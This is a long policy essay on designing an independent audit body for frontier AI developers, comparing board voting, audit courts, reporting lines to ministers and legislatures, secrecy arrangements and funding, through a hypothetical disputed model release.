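The White House removed a second member, the Republican Todd Inman, in March 2026. It said it had received reports that he drank on the job, harassed staff, misused government resources and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of this, according to AVweb's *White House Removes NTSB Board Member Todd Inman*, and said he had been given no reason for his dismissal. If the allegations are true, the dismissal may well have been deserved. A procedure like the one the European auditors use would have let him answer them before he lost his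 job.

Inman's removal left three members, exactly the quorum. DeLeeuw took office ten days later as the fourth member. Then the vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on 2 October, little more than three months after the Senate confirmed him for another term. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that he gave no reason for the timing. On 2 December the NTSB still listed only three members. If one falls ill, has a conflict of interest or is dismissed, the board can't adopt a report. In March the NTSB had nearly 1,250 open cases.

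Seats also sit empty for reasons other than dismissal. When Jennifer Homendy, now the chairwoman, joined in 2018, the NTSB had five members for the first time in more than four years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. One remedy is to let members stay on after their terms until a successor arrives, as NTSB members may. But the president and Senate can then replace those members at any time, which makes it awkward for them to criticise the administration.

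### Deadlock, dilution and party lines

An empty seat can also leave an even number of votes. If each of four members is right with probability 0.7, they split two against two about 26% of the time. If a finding needs three votes, the board reaches a correct one only 65% of the time, compared with 70% for a single head. Giving the chair a casting vote, as the European Court of Auditors does, raises the board's figure to 78.4%, the same as for a board of three.

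If a board has no casting vote, a tie can block an investigation, as happened at the US Federal Election Commission. The commission has six seats, at most three of them for one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation. In December 2020 its lawyers recommended pursuing a complaint about a payment to the actress Stormy Daniels before the 2016 election. When the commissioners voted in February 2021, one had recused himself and another was absent. The two Democrats present voted to go ahead, the two Republicans voted against, and the commission closed the case.

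Members can avoid a split by agreeing on weaker wording, which is harder to detect than a deadlock. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger nearly did this. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He thought the managers were fooling themselves. The commission published his analysis only as an appendix of personal observations, after he had threatened to withdraw his signature from the report. A less stubborn member might have let the matter drop, and readers would not have known about the disagreement.

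Partisan division did more visible damage to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 collapse. The commission examined banks, mortgage lenders and credit rating agencies. Democratic leaders appointed six of its members and Republican leaders appointed four. When it reported in January 2011, the six Democratic appointees endorsed the main findings and the four Republican appointees dissented in two separate statements, so readers could choose the explanation that suited their politics.

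A limit on members from one party, like the NTSB's, doesn't prevent such splits, and may encourage presidents to think of seats as belonging to parties. Requiring technical expertise probably helps more, since engineers of different parties can agree on why an aircraft broke up. It would help less with a question such as how much AI risk is too much, which is another reason to leave that question to legislators.

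Expertise usually comes from industry, though. According to Ryan's *Senate Panel Advances DeLeeuw for NTSB Seat*, DeLeeuw was American Airlines' managing director of safety and efficiency and had coordinated the airline's work with the NTSB on investigations for more than a decade. That experience must be useful to the board, and a board of five, unlike a board of three, can do without him when his former employer is under investigation.

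### The disputed release before a board of five

In the disputed release, the company plans to launch in two weeks. It objects that when the auditors tested how much its model helps with cyberattacks, they ran it without the final filters and on networks that were too easy to break into. With a board, the auditors would send their draft to the company and all five board members on the first day, and repeat the tests once they had the filters.

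The European Court of Auditors' procedure would be too slow for an AI board. Members have five working days to call for a decision by the whole Court, which would use up half of the ten working days available. The Court also can't normally hold formal votes by video. An AI board would need to meet remotely as a matter of routine and give members perhaps one day to call for a full vote.

Suppose that the new tests give mixed results. With the filters on, people of modest skill still break into some of the networks, but less often. The finding stands only if the model's help survives the filters and the networks were realistic enough for the result to mean something. The five members vote as follows:

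| Member | Does the help survive the filters? | Were the networks realistic enough? | Should the finding stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| **Result** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **No, 3–2** |

When the auditors' finding depends on two claims, a majority of the board can accept each claim while a majority still rejects the finding. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. It can happen without any member making a logical mistake, and the outcome then depends entirely on whether the board votes on each claim or on the finding as a whole. The company would ask for a single vote and the auditors for two. The board therefore needs to set the voting method before a case arises, so that the chair can't decide the result by choosing the method afterwards.

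Voting on each question probably suits an audit better. It lets the biologist on the board defer to the security engineer on the networks while keeping her own view of the filters. It also forces members to say where they disagree and makes it harder to add vague compromise wording. The board should publish all three counts, so that a regulator can see that much of the dispute is about the test networks and that another test could settle that part.

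Meanwhile, the minister who wants the release to go ahead starts telephoning board members. If all five supported the finding, he would have to change three minds. With a vote of three to two, he has to change only one, just as he would with a single head, and he can choose the most persuadable of the three. A board therefore protects least against pressure in close cases, which are also when a company or minister has most to gain by applying it.

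He could also leave a vacant seat unfilled and hope for a tie, or persuade two members to miss the vote if only three are otherwise available. Publishing the finding automatically on a fixed date, unless four members vote to withhold it, would defeat both tactics. Under that rule, the board could publish its votes and members' reasons alongside the finding, even if a majority disagreed with it.

If the board published its votes, the company would quote members C, D and E in its press release, and many readers would conclude that the auditors don't know what they are doing. But if the objection to the test networks proved correct, the reasons would already be on record, and the auditors could build better networks before the next release.

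## How does an audit court work, and could one judge AI companies?

An audit court does the ordinary work of a public auditor, but it can also judge whether an official broke the rules and impose a penalty. INTOSAI's *Justification statement* (2019) reports that 26% of supreme audit institutions have such powers. Many institutions with these powers follow the design of France's Cour des comptes, which dates from 1807.

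Even in France, judging is a small part of the court's work. The court and its regional chambers had about 1,800 full-time staff in 2025, and only about 43 of them worked on cases against officials. Most of the rest carry out audits. Six of the court's chambers divide up government by subject, such as defence or health, and a seventh tries the cases.

Members of an audit chamber, much like a board, decide together on provisional findings and send them to the organisation concerned, which can answer in writing and sometimes at a hearing. The chamber then settles the final text. The Cour des comptes' *Rapport annuel sur le suivi des recommandations des juridictions financières* (2025) explains that the organisation can respond again before publication, and that the court guarantees to print this response with the report. The court may leave a report unpublished if it contains legally protected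 secrets, including business secrets. An AI audit body would need a different rule, because nearly every audit of a frontier model will involve business secrets. It could remove the secrets and publish the rest.

### How a case reaches judgment

The members of the French court are magistrates and irremovable by law, so a government can't dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. France also has different people investigate, prosecute and judge cases.

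A prosecutor attached to the court receives reports of suspected breaches and alone decides whether to open a case. Most reports come from the court's own auditors or the regional chambers, which together sent 55 of the 77 received in 2024. Once the prosecutor opens a case, the president of the trial chamber appoints an investigating magistrate, who must look for evidence on both sides. After the investigation, the prosecutor has three months to send the case for trial, ask for more investigation or drop it. Judges who did not investigate the case hear it in public.

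One case, from Saint-Louis in eastern France, took 27 months from its opening to the appeal ruling. The prosecutor alleged that the president of a group of local councils had ordered the payment of a staff bonus without enough justification. According to *Arrêt 2025-06 Saint-Louis Agglomération* (2025), the prosecutor opened the case in September 2023 and sent it for trial in November 2024. The trial chamber ruled in March 2025, and the appeal court ruled in December.

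The person found liable pays a fine, and the court publishes the decision in France's official gazette (Chambre régionale des comptes Bretagne, *Webinaire RGP 2 ans après*, 2025). In 2024 the court imposed 26 fines of €1,000 to €10,000, averaging about €3,300. Even the largest would not matter to an AI developer, although a published judgment against a named executive might.

Appeals go to a separate financial appeal court. Its members are judges from the Cour des comptes and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, along with a few outside experts. The Conseil d'État can then review the appeal ruling on points of law.

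In a case about a public utility in Péronne, the trial chamber fined both the director and the accountant, partly because nobody had presented the accounts to the board. The appeal court reduced the accountant's fine because presenting them was the director's responsibility. An AI company's staff would need the same protection, or a court could punish a safety manager for the chief executive's decision.

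However, the head of the Cour des comptes chairs the appeal court, and the same prosecutor acts at trial and on appeal. An AI company would have reason to object if the head of the institution that fined it also presided over its appeal. A government designing an AI court could avoid this by sending appeals to the ordinary courts.

### What France changed in 2023

Until 2023, France held public accountants personally liable for irregularities in the accounts they kept, while a separate disciplinary court dealt with managers. Since January 2023, one chamber has tried both groups under a single list of ten offences. *Atteinte à la probité et responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics* (Henon and Goupil, 2025) says the reform was meant to make managers more responsible through simpler, unified rules and to give the accused stronger rights, including access to a new appeal court.

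The new chamber issued 14 rulings in 2024, which makes it busier than the old disciplinary court. The old court issued 51 between 2013 and 2019, or about seven a year, according to *Commentaire Décision n° 2025-1148 QPC du 18 juillet 2025* (2025). The comparison isn't exact, because the new chamber also tries accountants.

The reform also made one of the main offences harder to prove, because the prosecutor must now show both a serious fault and a significant financial loss. In a case about France Médias Monde, the state's international broadcaster, the judges found serious faults but rejected a charge against its management because they did not find that the faults had caused a significant loss.

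Requiring proof of loss for a conviction would be a mistake in AI cases, because the court would have to acquit a developer that skipped a required safety test but by luck caused no loss. The law should make skipping the test an offence in itself. French law already does something similar for officials who fail to produce their accounts.

The law also has to say who can be tried. French local politicians are only partly subject to the court, and Miller notes that most countries with audit courts exempt government ministers. If an AI law covered employees but exempted directors, a company could have its directors make the riskiest decisions.

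### Approval before the event in Portugal

The French trial chamber rules on past conduct. Portugal's audit court, the Tribunal de Contas, can act earlier, because some public contracts need its approval before they take effect. This prior approval is the closest parallel in public audit to reviewing an AI model before its release.

The Portuguese judges check whether a contract is lawful and whether the budget covers it, not whether it is a good idea. Under the procedure Portugal adopted in 1997, a contract counted as approved if the court did not refuse it within 30 working days, excluding any time the court spent waiting for missing documents.

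An AI court could check a developer's file in the same way, by asking whether the company had run the required tests, fixed the problems it had promised to fix and reported its incidents. Stopping the clock would give the company a reason to submit a complete file on the first day. Automatic approval is riskier, because an understaffed court that ran out of time would let dangerous models through. If silence meant refusal, understaffing would delay harmless models instead.

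Prior approval suits contracts better than models in one respect. The text of a signed contract normally stays the same, whereas a developer may change a model or its filters every few weeks, so the law would have to say which changes need a new approval. The court might also be reluctant to find fault later with a release it had approved, so different judges should handle any later case.

### What a fair trial would require

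INTOSAI's *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019), also called INTOSAI-P 50, sets out twelve principles for audit institutions with judicial powers:

- **Law:** legislation defines the offences and penalties, and a time limit applies to prosecution.
- **Judges:** the law protects their independence, especially against removal, and they take no part in investigating the cases they decide.
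- **Evidence:** the institution has a legal right to the information it needs, including some legally protected secrets.
- **Defence:** the accused learns the charges promptly, sees the evidence, has time to answer, can use a lawyer and receives a reasoned decision.
- **Result:** the decision is open to challenge, the penalty takes effect, and the institution does not impose the same kind of penalty twice for one breach.
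- **Conduct:** the institution controls the quality of its procedure, finishes in a reasonable time and makes its judgments public.

These protections would make a finding about an AI company more credible. A reader who can't test a model can still see that the company knew the evidence against it, answered it and received reasons from judges the government couldn't dismiss. The company would also have to obey the ruling, whereas it can ignore an ordinary auditor's report.

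The right to see the evidence is a particular problem in AI cases. If a finding depends on secret test questions, the company's lawyers must be able to examine them, and the company could then train its next model to pass. The auditors would need new questions after every trial. A judge could limit access to a few lawyers and outside experts, but that would make it harder for the company to prepare a technical defence.

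INTOSAI-P 50 also keeps judges' individual opinions secret, unless national law allows their release, to protect the judges from pressure. Readers would therefore not learn that a judge with a security background had disagreed, though they could learn of a dissent on the US transport safety board.

A fair trial would be hard to shorten. In the case decided in Cour des comptes' *Arrêt n° S-2026-0591* (2026), French regional auditors reported their suspicions in January 2024 and the prosecutor acted in March, but the trial chamber did not rule until 2026. Judges also need time after a hearing to agree and write their reasons, which took four weeks in Cour des comptes' *Arrêt n° S-2026-0200* (2026), a case about an arts association in New Caledonia.

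A court also tends to employ people who understand law and accounts, and may have nobody who can tell whether a hacking test was realistic. France's appeal court seats outside experts alongside its professional judges. An AI court could similarly reserve seats for engineers, who would need the same protection from dismissal as the other judges.

Audit courts often have weak links with parliament, though France is an exception. Its constitution requires the Cour des comptes to assist both parliament and government, and members of the court and its regional chambers gave evidence at 87 parliamentary hearings in 2025. Judicial powers also do not guarantee clean government. Cross-country research has linked audit courts with higher perceived corruption, although other differences between the countries may explain this.

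### Are there any rules for an AI court to apply?

A serious objection to an AI court is that AI auditing has no settled rules for it to apply, and a court that invents an offence after the event is unfair to the accused. INTOSAI-P 50 lists the need for a law that defines liability as its first principle.

The European Commission can now enforce the EU AI Act's duties on the developers of the riskiest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Australia's planned duties are not yet law.

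A court could apply many of these rules without settling any scientific dispute. Judges can use records and witnesses to decide whether a company reported an incident on time or ran the tests that its own framework requires. But a company that writes its own framework can keep its promises vague. If it has promised only to "consider" delaying a dangerous release, a court can do little once the company has considered a delay and decided against it.

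The EU's duty to reduce serious risks is harder to judge, because someone has to decide how much reduction is enough. The French judges face a similar problem with "significant" losses, because the law sets no amount. In a case about the Eure department, where officials had paid a fraudster after inadequate checks, the judges compared the loss with the department's finances. The appeal court upheld this approach in February 2025, and the judges still haven't set a fixed threshold.

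Judges can therefore make a vague rule more specific, one case at a time. But at 14 rulings a year they would take a long time to cover frontier AI, and some models would be obsolete before the court ruled on them. Legislators or standards bodies would have to set the main limits, such as how much help with hacking a model may give, and revise them regularly.

### Borrowing parts of a court

An audit body can copy some of a court's protections without becoming a court, and the simplest is a hearing before publication. Both sides would question each other's experts before the body's head or board decided, and the body would publish the company's final response with the report. A one-day hearing could fit into a two-week schedule if the company received the evidence a few days before it.

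An appeal panel would cost more but could correct mistakes. Two engineers and a judge, none of whom had worked on the audit, could review a contested finding within a week. They should decide only whether the auditors followed their procedure and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Every company would appeal if doing so could delay publication beyond the planned release, so the law should also prevent such delays.

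Judges could also give public opinions without any power to block a decision. Sweden has done this since 1909 through Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who examine bills before parliament votes on them. The government can go ahead against their advice, but it has to do so in public.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses Lagrådet as a precedent for a new independent body on AI. It calls for every frontier developer to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

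The proposed body would review these answers about who holds control, rather than the models. According to the proposal, "it does not inspect weights and it does not certify safety." Unlike Lagrådet, which is a panel of judges, it would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law. No laboratory under review could have a seat. The body would show a company its judgement before publishing it, and would print the company's reply unchanged beside it.

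Under the proposal, participating laboratories and investors would pay a levy, and none could contribute more than 20% of the total. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. The body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

The idea would be cheap to carry out, and a government could start before settling how to test a model. It would show whether anyone at a company has the authority to stop a release, which a capability test can't. But a company could answer all three questions perfectly and still release a dangerous model because the person with that authority made a bad decision.

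The comparison with Lagrådet is also weaker than it looks, because members of parliament can vote down a bill that the Swedish judges criticise, whereas nobody would necessarily have the power to act on the new body's criticism of a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors and customers would apply pressure, but accept that durable oversight will need legislation. They present their historical examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the scheme would work. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

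### The disputed release before a court

Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, and a French-style audit court enforces it. Two weeks before launch, the company in the disputed release objects that the tests left out filters, used unrealistic networks and did not compare the model with its rivals.

The court could not reach a judgment before the model's planned release. In France, the prosecutor's decision after an investigation can take three months by itself. The company may also not have broken any law, because it has not released the model yet. It could release the model on schedule and face trial a year or two later.

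At the trial, the judges could probably settle the dispute about the filters from records of when the company finished them and whether it offered them to the auditors. They would need experts to say whether the networks were realistic. The complaint about rival models would be no defence, though it might reduce the penalty. Other developers would learn from a well-reasoned judgment what counts as serious help, but it would come too late for anyone attacked in the meantime.

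The court would need emergency powers to act before the release. A judge could hear both sides within three days and postpone the release for ten days while the auditors repeated their tests with the filters on. The judge would only have to decide whether the evidence justified a short delay. Some audit courts already have interim powers. Miller notes that Italian prosecutors can order precautionary financial measures before a case ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop for AI, which only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

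The minister who wants the release to go ahead can't dismiss the judges, but can put pressure on the prosecutor if only the prosecutor can ask for the emergency order. In France, the government appoints the prosecutor. The law should therefore let the auditors apply to the judge themselves.

A Swedish-style panel of three judges would read the draft finding and the company's reply, hold a short hearing and publish its opinion a few days before the release. The judges might conclude that the auditors had given the company a fair chance to supply its filters, but that the tests supported a narrower claim than the draft made. The auditors could then correct the draft. The company could still release the model on the planned day, though customers and legislators would already have the judges' opinion.

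## Should the body report to the legislature, to ministers or to both?

A reporting line determines who receives an audit body's findings, who can delay them and who must respond to them. An AI audit body could report to a minister, to the legislature, to both or directly to the public. The best choice is probably to report to the minister and the legislature on the same day and immediately publish a version of the findings. A minister or regulator can then act before a model is released, and if neither does, legislators can find out why.

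### Four reporting lines

The table gives a working example of each reporting line. US inspectors general, who report to both, are auditors inside federal departments.

| Line | Who sees the draft | Who can delay the report | Who must answer it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a minister (Britain's AISI) | The minister's department, and often the developer | The minister | Nobody, unless a law requires it |
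| To the legislature (Britain's National Audit Office) | The audited body, to check the facts | Nobody outside the office, though disputed facts take time to settle | The government, normally within two months of a committee's report on the subject |
| To both (US inspectors general) | The part of the department under audit | The department's head, who has 30 days to forward a regular report to Congress and seven to forward an urgent warning | The department's head, who can send comments with the report |
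| To the public (the US transport safety board, NTSB) | Companies and agencies involved in the accident check the facts but do not see the draft conclusions | The board, or a president who leaves it without a quorum | The transport secretary, within 90 days of receiving a recommendation |

A minister can read a secret report without special arrangements and may be able to act on it within hours. But a minister who wants an AI system's release to go ahead can ask for more tests or leave the report unanswered, and outsiders may never learn that the report exists.

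Reporting to the legislature takes that choice away from ministers. The head of the National Audit Office (NAO) decides how to report to Parliament, and its staff do not report to a minister. A department also can't replace the NAO as its auditor after a critical report, according to the NAO's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026). The drawback is that legislators need weeks to arrange a hearing and can't hold one while Parliament is dissolved for an election.

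US inspectors general must keep both the head of their department and Congress informed. When they find a particularly serious problem, they immediately warn the department's head, who must pass the warning to Congress within seven days. This would suit an AI audit body inside a ministry, because the minister would hear first but couldn't keep the finding from legislators. But the arrangement depends on inspectors feeling safe enough to send the warning. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

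Publishing directly is the quickest way to warn customers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reply. The US transport secretary has to answer the NTSB's recommendations, but the airlines and manufacturers that receive many of them don't have to.

### How the Public Accounts Committee uses an audit

The best-known route for an audit body to report to a legislature is through the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office supported 57 of the committee's evidence sessions in 2025-26, about two a week when Parliament was sitting.

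One of its longest-running cases concerns military housing. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence sold long leases on 55,000 family homes to a company called Annington and rented them back. The case went through the usual five stages:

1. **Report.** The NAO published its findings on the deal in January 2018.
2. **Hearing.** The committee questioned officials in public. The main witness at such hearings is the department's accounting officer. MPs ask how well the department carried out a policy, and mostly leave the merits of the policy to others.
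3. **Recommendations.** The committee published its own report. It estimated that the ministry was between £2.2 billion and £4.2 billion worse off after 21 years than if it had kept the homes. It called for a plan to cut the share of empty homes to at most 10% within three years, and wanted the details by 30 November 2018.
4. **Reply.** The government answered in October 2018 with a Treasury Minute, its formal reply to the committee. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, officials take each recommendation in turn, state whether the government agrees, and record when it acted or expects to act.
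5. **Later checks.** The Treasury publishes progress reports, lately about twice a year. The committee will recall accounting officers if it is dissatisfied, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report*, the web page that collects these updates.

The government agreed to reduce the number of empty homes by March 2022. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) shows that in September 2025 the ministry still had 8,926 empty homes out of 47,045, or 19%, and had moved its target date to November 2026. By 2025 the Treasury had covered the case in a dozen progress reports. This reporting kept the ministry from quietly dropping the recommendation, but the committee had no power to make the ministry carry it out.

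Recommendations about AI have met similar delays. In May 2026 the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where AISI began, updated the Public Accounts Committee on six recommendations about the government's own use of AI. Most of the deadlines had moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

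### How many recommendations do governments carry out?

The National Audit Office made 1,716 recommendations between April 2019 and March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Government bodies had accepted 1,655 (96%) at least in part and carried out 1,178 (69%). They were still working on another 401. These figures exclude the committee's own recommendations, although the committee often takes up the same problems as the auditor.

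In the United States, GAO measures the share of its recommendations that agencies have carried out after five years. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* puts the figure at 77%, against a target of 80%. Until that year GAO had allowed four years, but it found that agencies needed longer as problems grew more complex and involved more agencies.

The difference between 69% and 77% doesn't show that the American system works better. Every American recommendation had five years to take effect, whereas the British figure includes some that were only about a year old when the NAO published it. Both offices also calculate their own figures, and an auditor can raise its figure by recommending things that departments already plan to do.

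The figures show that auditors without enforcement powers can get results from government. They are less encouraging for AI, because a recommendation that a developer carries out after five years would concern a model that hardly anyone still uses. An AI audit body should therefore measure how many serious problems developers fix before release, and how many they fix within 30 days of a finding.

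### A company owes no reply

The British procedure works partly because a department has to take part. Its accounting officer expects to face the committee again, Parliament votes its money, and the Treasury collects its answers. None of this applies to an AI developer. A committee can summon the developer's executives and publicise what it learns, but the developer does not have to reply formally to the recommendations unless the law requires it.

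American law has the same gap. The head of an agency must tell Congress and GAO within 180 days what the agency has done or plans to do about a GAO recommendation. The U.S. Code's *Agency reports* (2019) section defines an agency as a federal body or the government of the District of Columbia. If GAO recommended that OpenAI improve its safeguards, this law would not require the company to respond.

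Organisations outside the civil service can also respond to committee reports through a similar procedure. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026) for January contain the BBC's response to one report and the government's responses to six others. But the BBC is a public corporation that depends on the licence fee, so it has more reason to cooperate than a private developer does.

Even the power to summon witnesses is limited when a company is foreign. In 2018 a Commons committee investigating disinformation repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to give evidence. He refused and sent other executives, and the committee could not compel him to appear while he stayed outside Britain. It did obtain internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed, by ordering the founder of an American app company that was suing Facebook to hand them over when he visited London.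 The committee published about 250 pages of them that December.

That episode drew more publicity than many audits do, but it depended on a visitor who happened to have the papers with him. The US Congress is better placed because the leading developers are American and it can subpoena their staff and records. But neither legislature can count on getting a useful written answer, and an executive can get through a hearing by making vague promises.

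The law should therefore require a named executive at the developer to answer each finding in writing. For each recommendation, the executive would have to state what the company will do and by when, or why it refuses. The deadline could be two days for a finding about a model close to release and 30 days for others, with fines for silence or false statements. The company could still reject every recommendation, but the committee could then question the executive about the written refusal.

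The regulator or minister should have to reply as well. A committee has more influence over officials than over a foreign company, and can ask them why they allowed a release despite the finding.

### What *Bowsher v. Synar* rules out

A legislature might also want its auditor to have the power to stop a dangerous release. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) prevents Congress from giving its auditor that power.

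The case concerned a 1985 law that set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was likely to exceed a limit, the comptroller general had to review estimates from the White House and congressional budget offices and work out the necessary spending cuts. The president then had to order those cuts without changing them. Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, challenged it in court.

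The Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion reasoned as follows:

- Congress can't keep the power to remove an officer who executes the law, except by impeachment.
- Congress can remove the comptroller general by joint resolution for causes as broad as "inefficiency", which makes the comptroller general answerable to Congress.
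- Deciding on the cuts was executive work, because it meant interpreting the law, judging the facts and giving the president an order.
- The comptroller general therefore could not do it.

Two of the seven justices, Stevens and Marshall, agreed with the result for a different reason. They thought Congress could not make national policy through its own agent, because the Constitution requires a bill to pass both chambers and go to the president.

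Justice White argued in dissent that the threat of removal was too remote to matter, since the president can veto a joint resolution. Justice Blackmun would have struck down the removal power, which Congress had never used, and kept the deficit law. Their view of the practical risk was reasonable, but the majority was concerned that Congress held the power, even if it was unlikely to use it.

A US audit body attached to Congress can investigate a frontier model and report what it finds, but it can't block the model's release. Congress couldn't get round this by ordering the president to block every model the body judged dangerous, because the Supreme Court struck down a 1985 law that made an auditor's conclusions binding on the president. The Court's later reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves some doubt about whether the body could even inspect companies to check that they obey the law.

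Congress could instead require a regulator under the president to consider the finding and publish a reasoned answer before the release date. This would probably satisfy *Bowsher* if the regulator were free to disagree, because the audit body would then inform the decision without making it.

No rule in Britain prevents Parliament from giving an officer of the Commons power to stop the release of an AI system. That would probably be a mistake, because the officer would then have to audit the results of their own decisions.

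### Reporting what can't be published

Some findings about AI are too dangerous to publish in full, but legislatures already handle secret reports from auditors. GAO could not publish some of its 671 products from the 2025 fiscal year because they contained classified or sensitive information.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a working model for giving legislators access to secret material. It has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own members. The committee can examine classified evidence about the intelligence agencies, although ministers may withhold some of it. The Official Secrets Act binds committee members for life.

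The committee sends each report to the prime minister before publication. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can remove material that would damage the agencies' work. The published report must state whether anything was removed, and the committee can report separately to the prime minister on that material.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the government can delay publication. The committee sent its report on the threat from Russia to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, on 17 October 2019. He did not clear it until after the general election in December. By then the old committee had ceased to exist, and the government took until July 2020 to set up a new one, which published the report that month. A nine-month wait would make most findings about a new AI model useless. The law for an AI audit body should give the government perhaps two days to request cuts, then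 allow publication unless a judge orders otherwise.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose dividing findings into unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory and classified details of capabilities. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency. For the disputed release, the three versions might look like this:

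| Version | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The claim under test, the result, how sure the auditors are, the company's objection and a notice that some details are missing |
| Company | Named staff at the developer | Test records, the filters that failed and enough detail to repeat the tests |
| Classified | The minister, security agencies and cleared legislators | The attack methods and the real networks at risk |

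Nguyen and colleagues want the scheme in place before the first secret finding, because officials tend to widen secrecy rules that nobody has defined. They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The audit body should therefore keep the classified version on separate systems and let cleared legislators read it in a secure room.

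Dividing a report also creates a risk that the public version will mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. For instance, it might give a reassuring average and leave out the one attack that worked every time. Someone outside the audit body should read all three versions and be able to say publicly if the public one is misleading. Legislators with security clearance, from more than one party, could do this without disclosing the details.

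### Can politicians be trusted with an audit?

Legislators may lack the knowledge to use an audit well. Auditors and officials told OECD/IDI that committees often lack specialists and lose what they have learned when staff leave. OECD/IDI also cite a survey of 100 parliamentary chambers in which 90% received reports from their auditors but only 66% had clear procedures for reviewing them.

Some parliaments have reduced this problem. Each member of the German parliament's budget committee specialises in one area of spending for a full term, and the committee's audit subcommittee goes through the federal auditor's findings. The NAO lends staff to around ten British parliamentary committees a year. An AI audit body could lend engineers in the same way.

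These measures would help less with AI than with public spending. An MP doesn't need training to ask why half-finished homes stand empty, but may be unable to judge whether a test network was realistic. Legislators should therefore mainly question how the company and the regulator responded to an audit, and leave technical disputes to the auditors and any experts who review their work.

Partisanship is harder to avoid. The governing party holds most of the seats on the Public Accounts Committee when it has a Commons majority, but an opposition MP chairs the committee. The committee focuses on how officials carried out a policy, which also gives the parties less to disagree about, and it usually agrees its reports without a vote. A question such as whether to delay a profitable model would divide members more sharply. In the United States, where the majority party chairs every committee, a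 chair who supports the administration can decline to hold a hearing, and a right to publish directly would matter most in that case.

Politicians who choose whom to audit can also use that power to damage their opponents. OECD/IDI found that some auditors worried that some requests were made for this purpose. This risk grows when an auditor relies on requests for its work. GAO devoted 96% of its audit resources in the 2025 fiscal year to work that Congress had requested or required, and the other 4% to work it started on its own authority.

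A legislator might ask an AI audit body to investigate a developer whose owner funds the other party's campaigns. OECD/IDI recommend written rules on who may request an audit, what the request may cover and how the auditor decides. An AI audit body could also publish every request and test comparable models from rival developers in the same way. Readers could then see whether a real problem exposed by a biased request also affected competitors' models.

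Another American practice would be risky for AI audits. Legislators who request a GAO report can ask for publication to be delayed by up to 30 days while they prepare. If the report warned about an unreleased model, a legislator friendly to the company could keep the warning from the public until the model was on sale.

These are good reasons to limit legislators' power over an audit, but they don't make it safer for the body to report only to a minister. Ministers also belong to parties, seldom have technical training, and may have promised voters investment that a critical finding would endanger.

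### Four days before the release

Suppose the auditors in the disputed release repeat their tests with the final filters and confirm the finding four days before launch. No parliamentary committee could hold a proper hearing in that time, so whoever has the power to delay the release needs the finding at once.

The audit body would send the full report to the minister, the regulator and the cleared legislators in the same hour, and publish the public version that day. The company would have two days to reply. The regulator would then announce, with reasons, whether it was delaying the release. A minister who wanted the auditors to wait would have to ask in writing and send the committee a copy.

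A hearing within a month would come too late to stop the release. But when making their decision, the minister and the regulator would know that they would soon have to defend it in public to legislators who had already read the auditors' warning.

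## How could AI companies capture the body, and what resists it?

AI companies could bias an audit body's judgement through its budget, its staff's careers, its need for model access and technical help, or an outlook that auditors come to share with the people they audit. Ministers can do much the same when they want a national company to win.

Each kind of pressure is stronger in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A school inspector who falls out with one headteacher still has thousands of other schools to inspect. An AI audit body that falls out with one of five developers could lose a fifth of its income, and its engineers could lose one of their few potential future employers.

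### Money

Suppose five developers each voluntarily pay an audit body $20 million a year, and one stops paying after a critical report. The body has to cancel tests or dismiss staff, and its managers will remember this when they draft their next report on the other four. A single firm has much less influence over the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, so the average firm pays about 0.03% of the members' total, though the largest pay far more.

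A compulsory levy would take away the developer's choice. The legislature sets a formula, such as a share of each developer's revenue, and every developer pays into a common fund. The audit body draws its budget from the fund regardless of its findings. Fixing the rate for several years at a time would also spare the body from arguing about money every year with the companies it audits.

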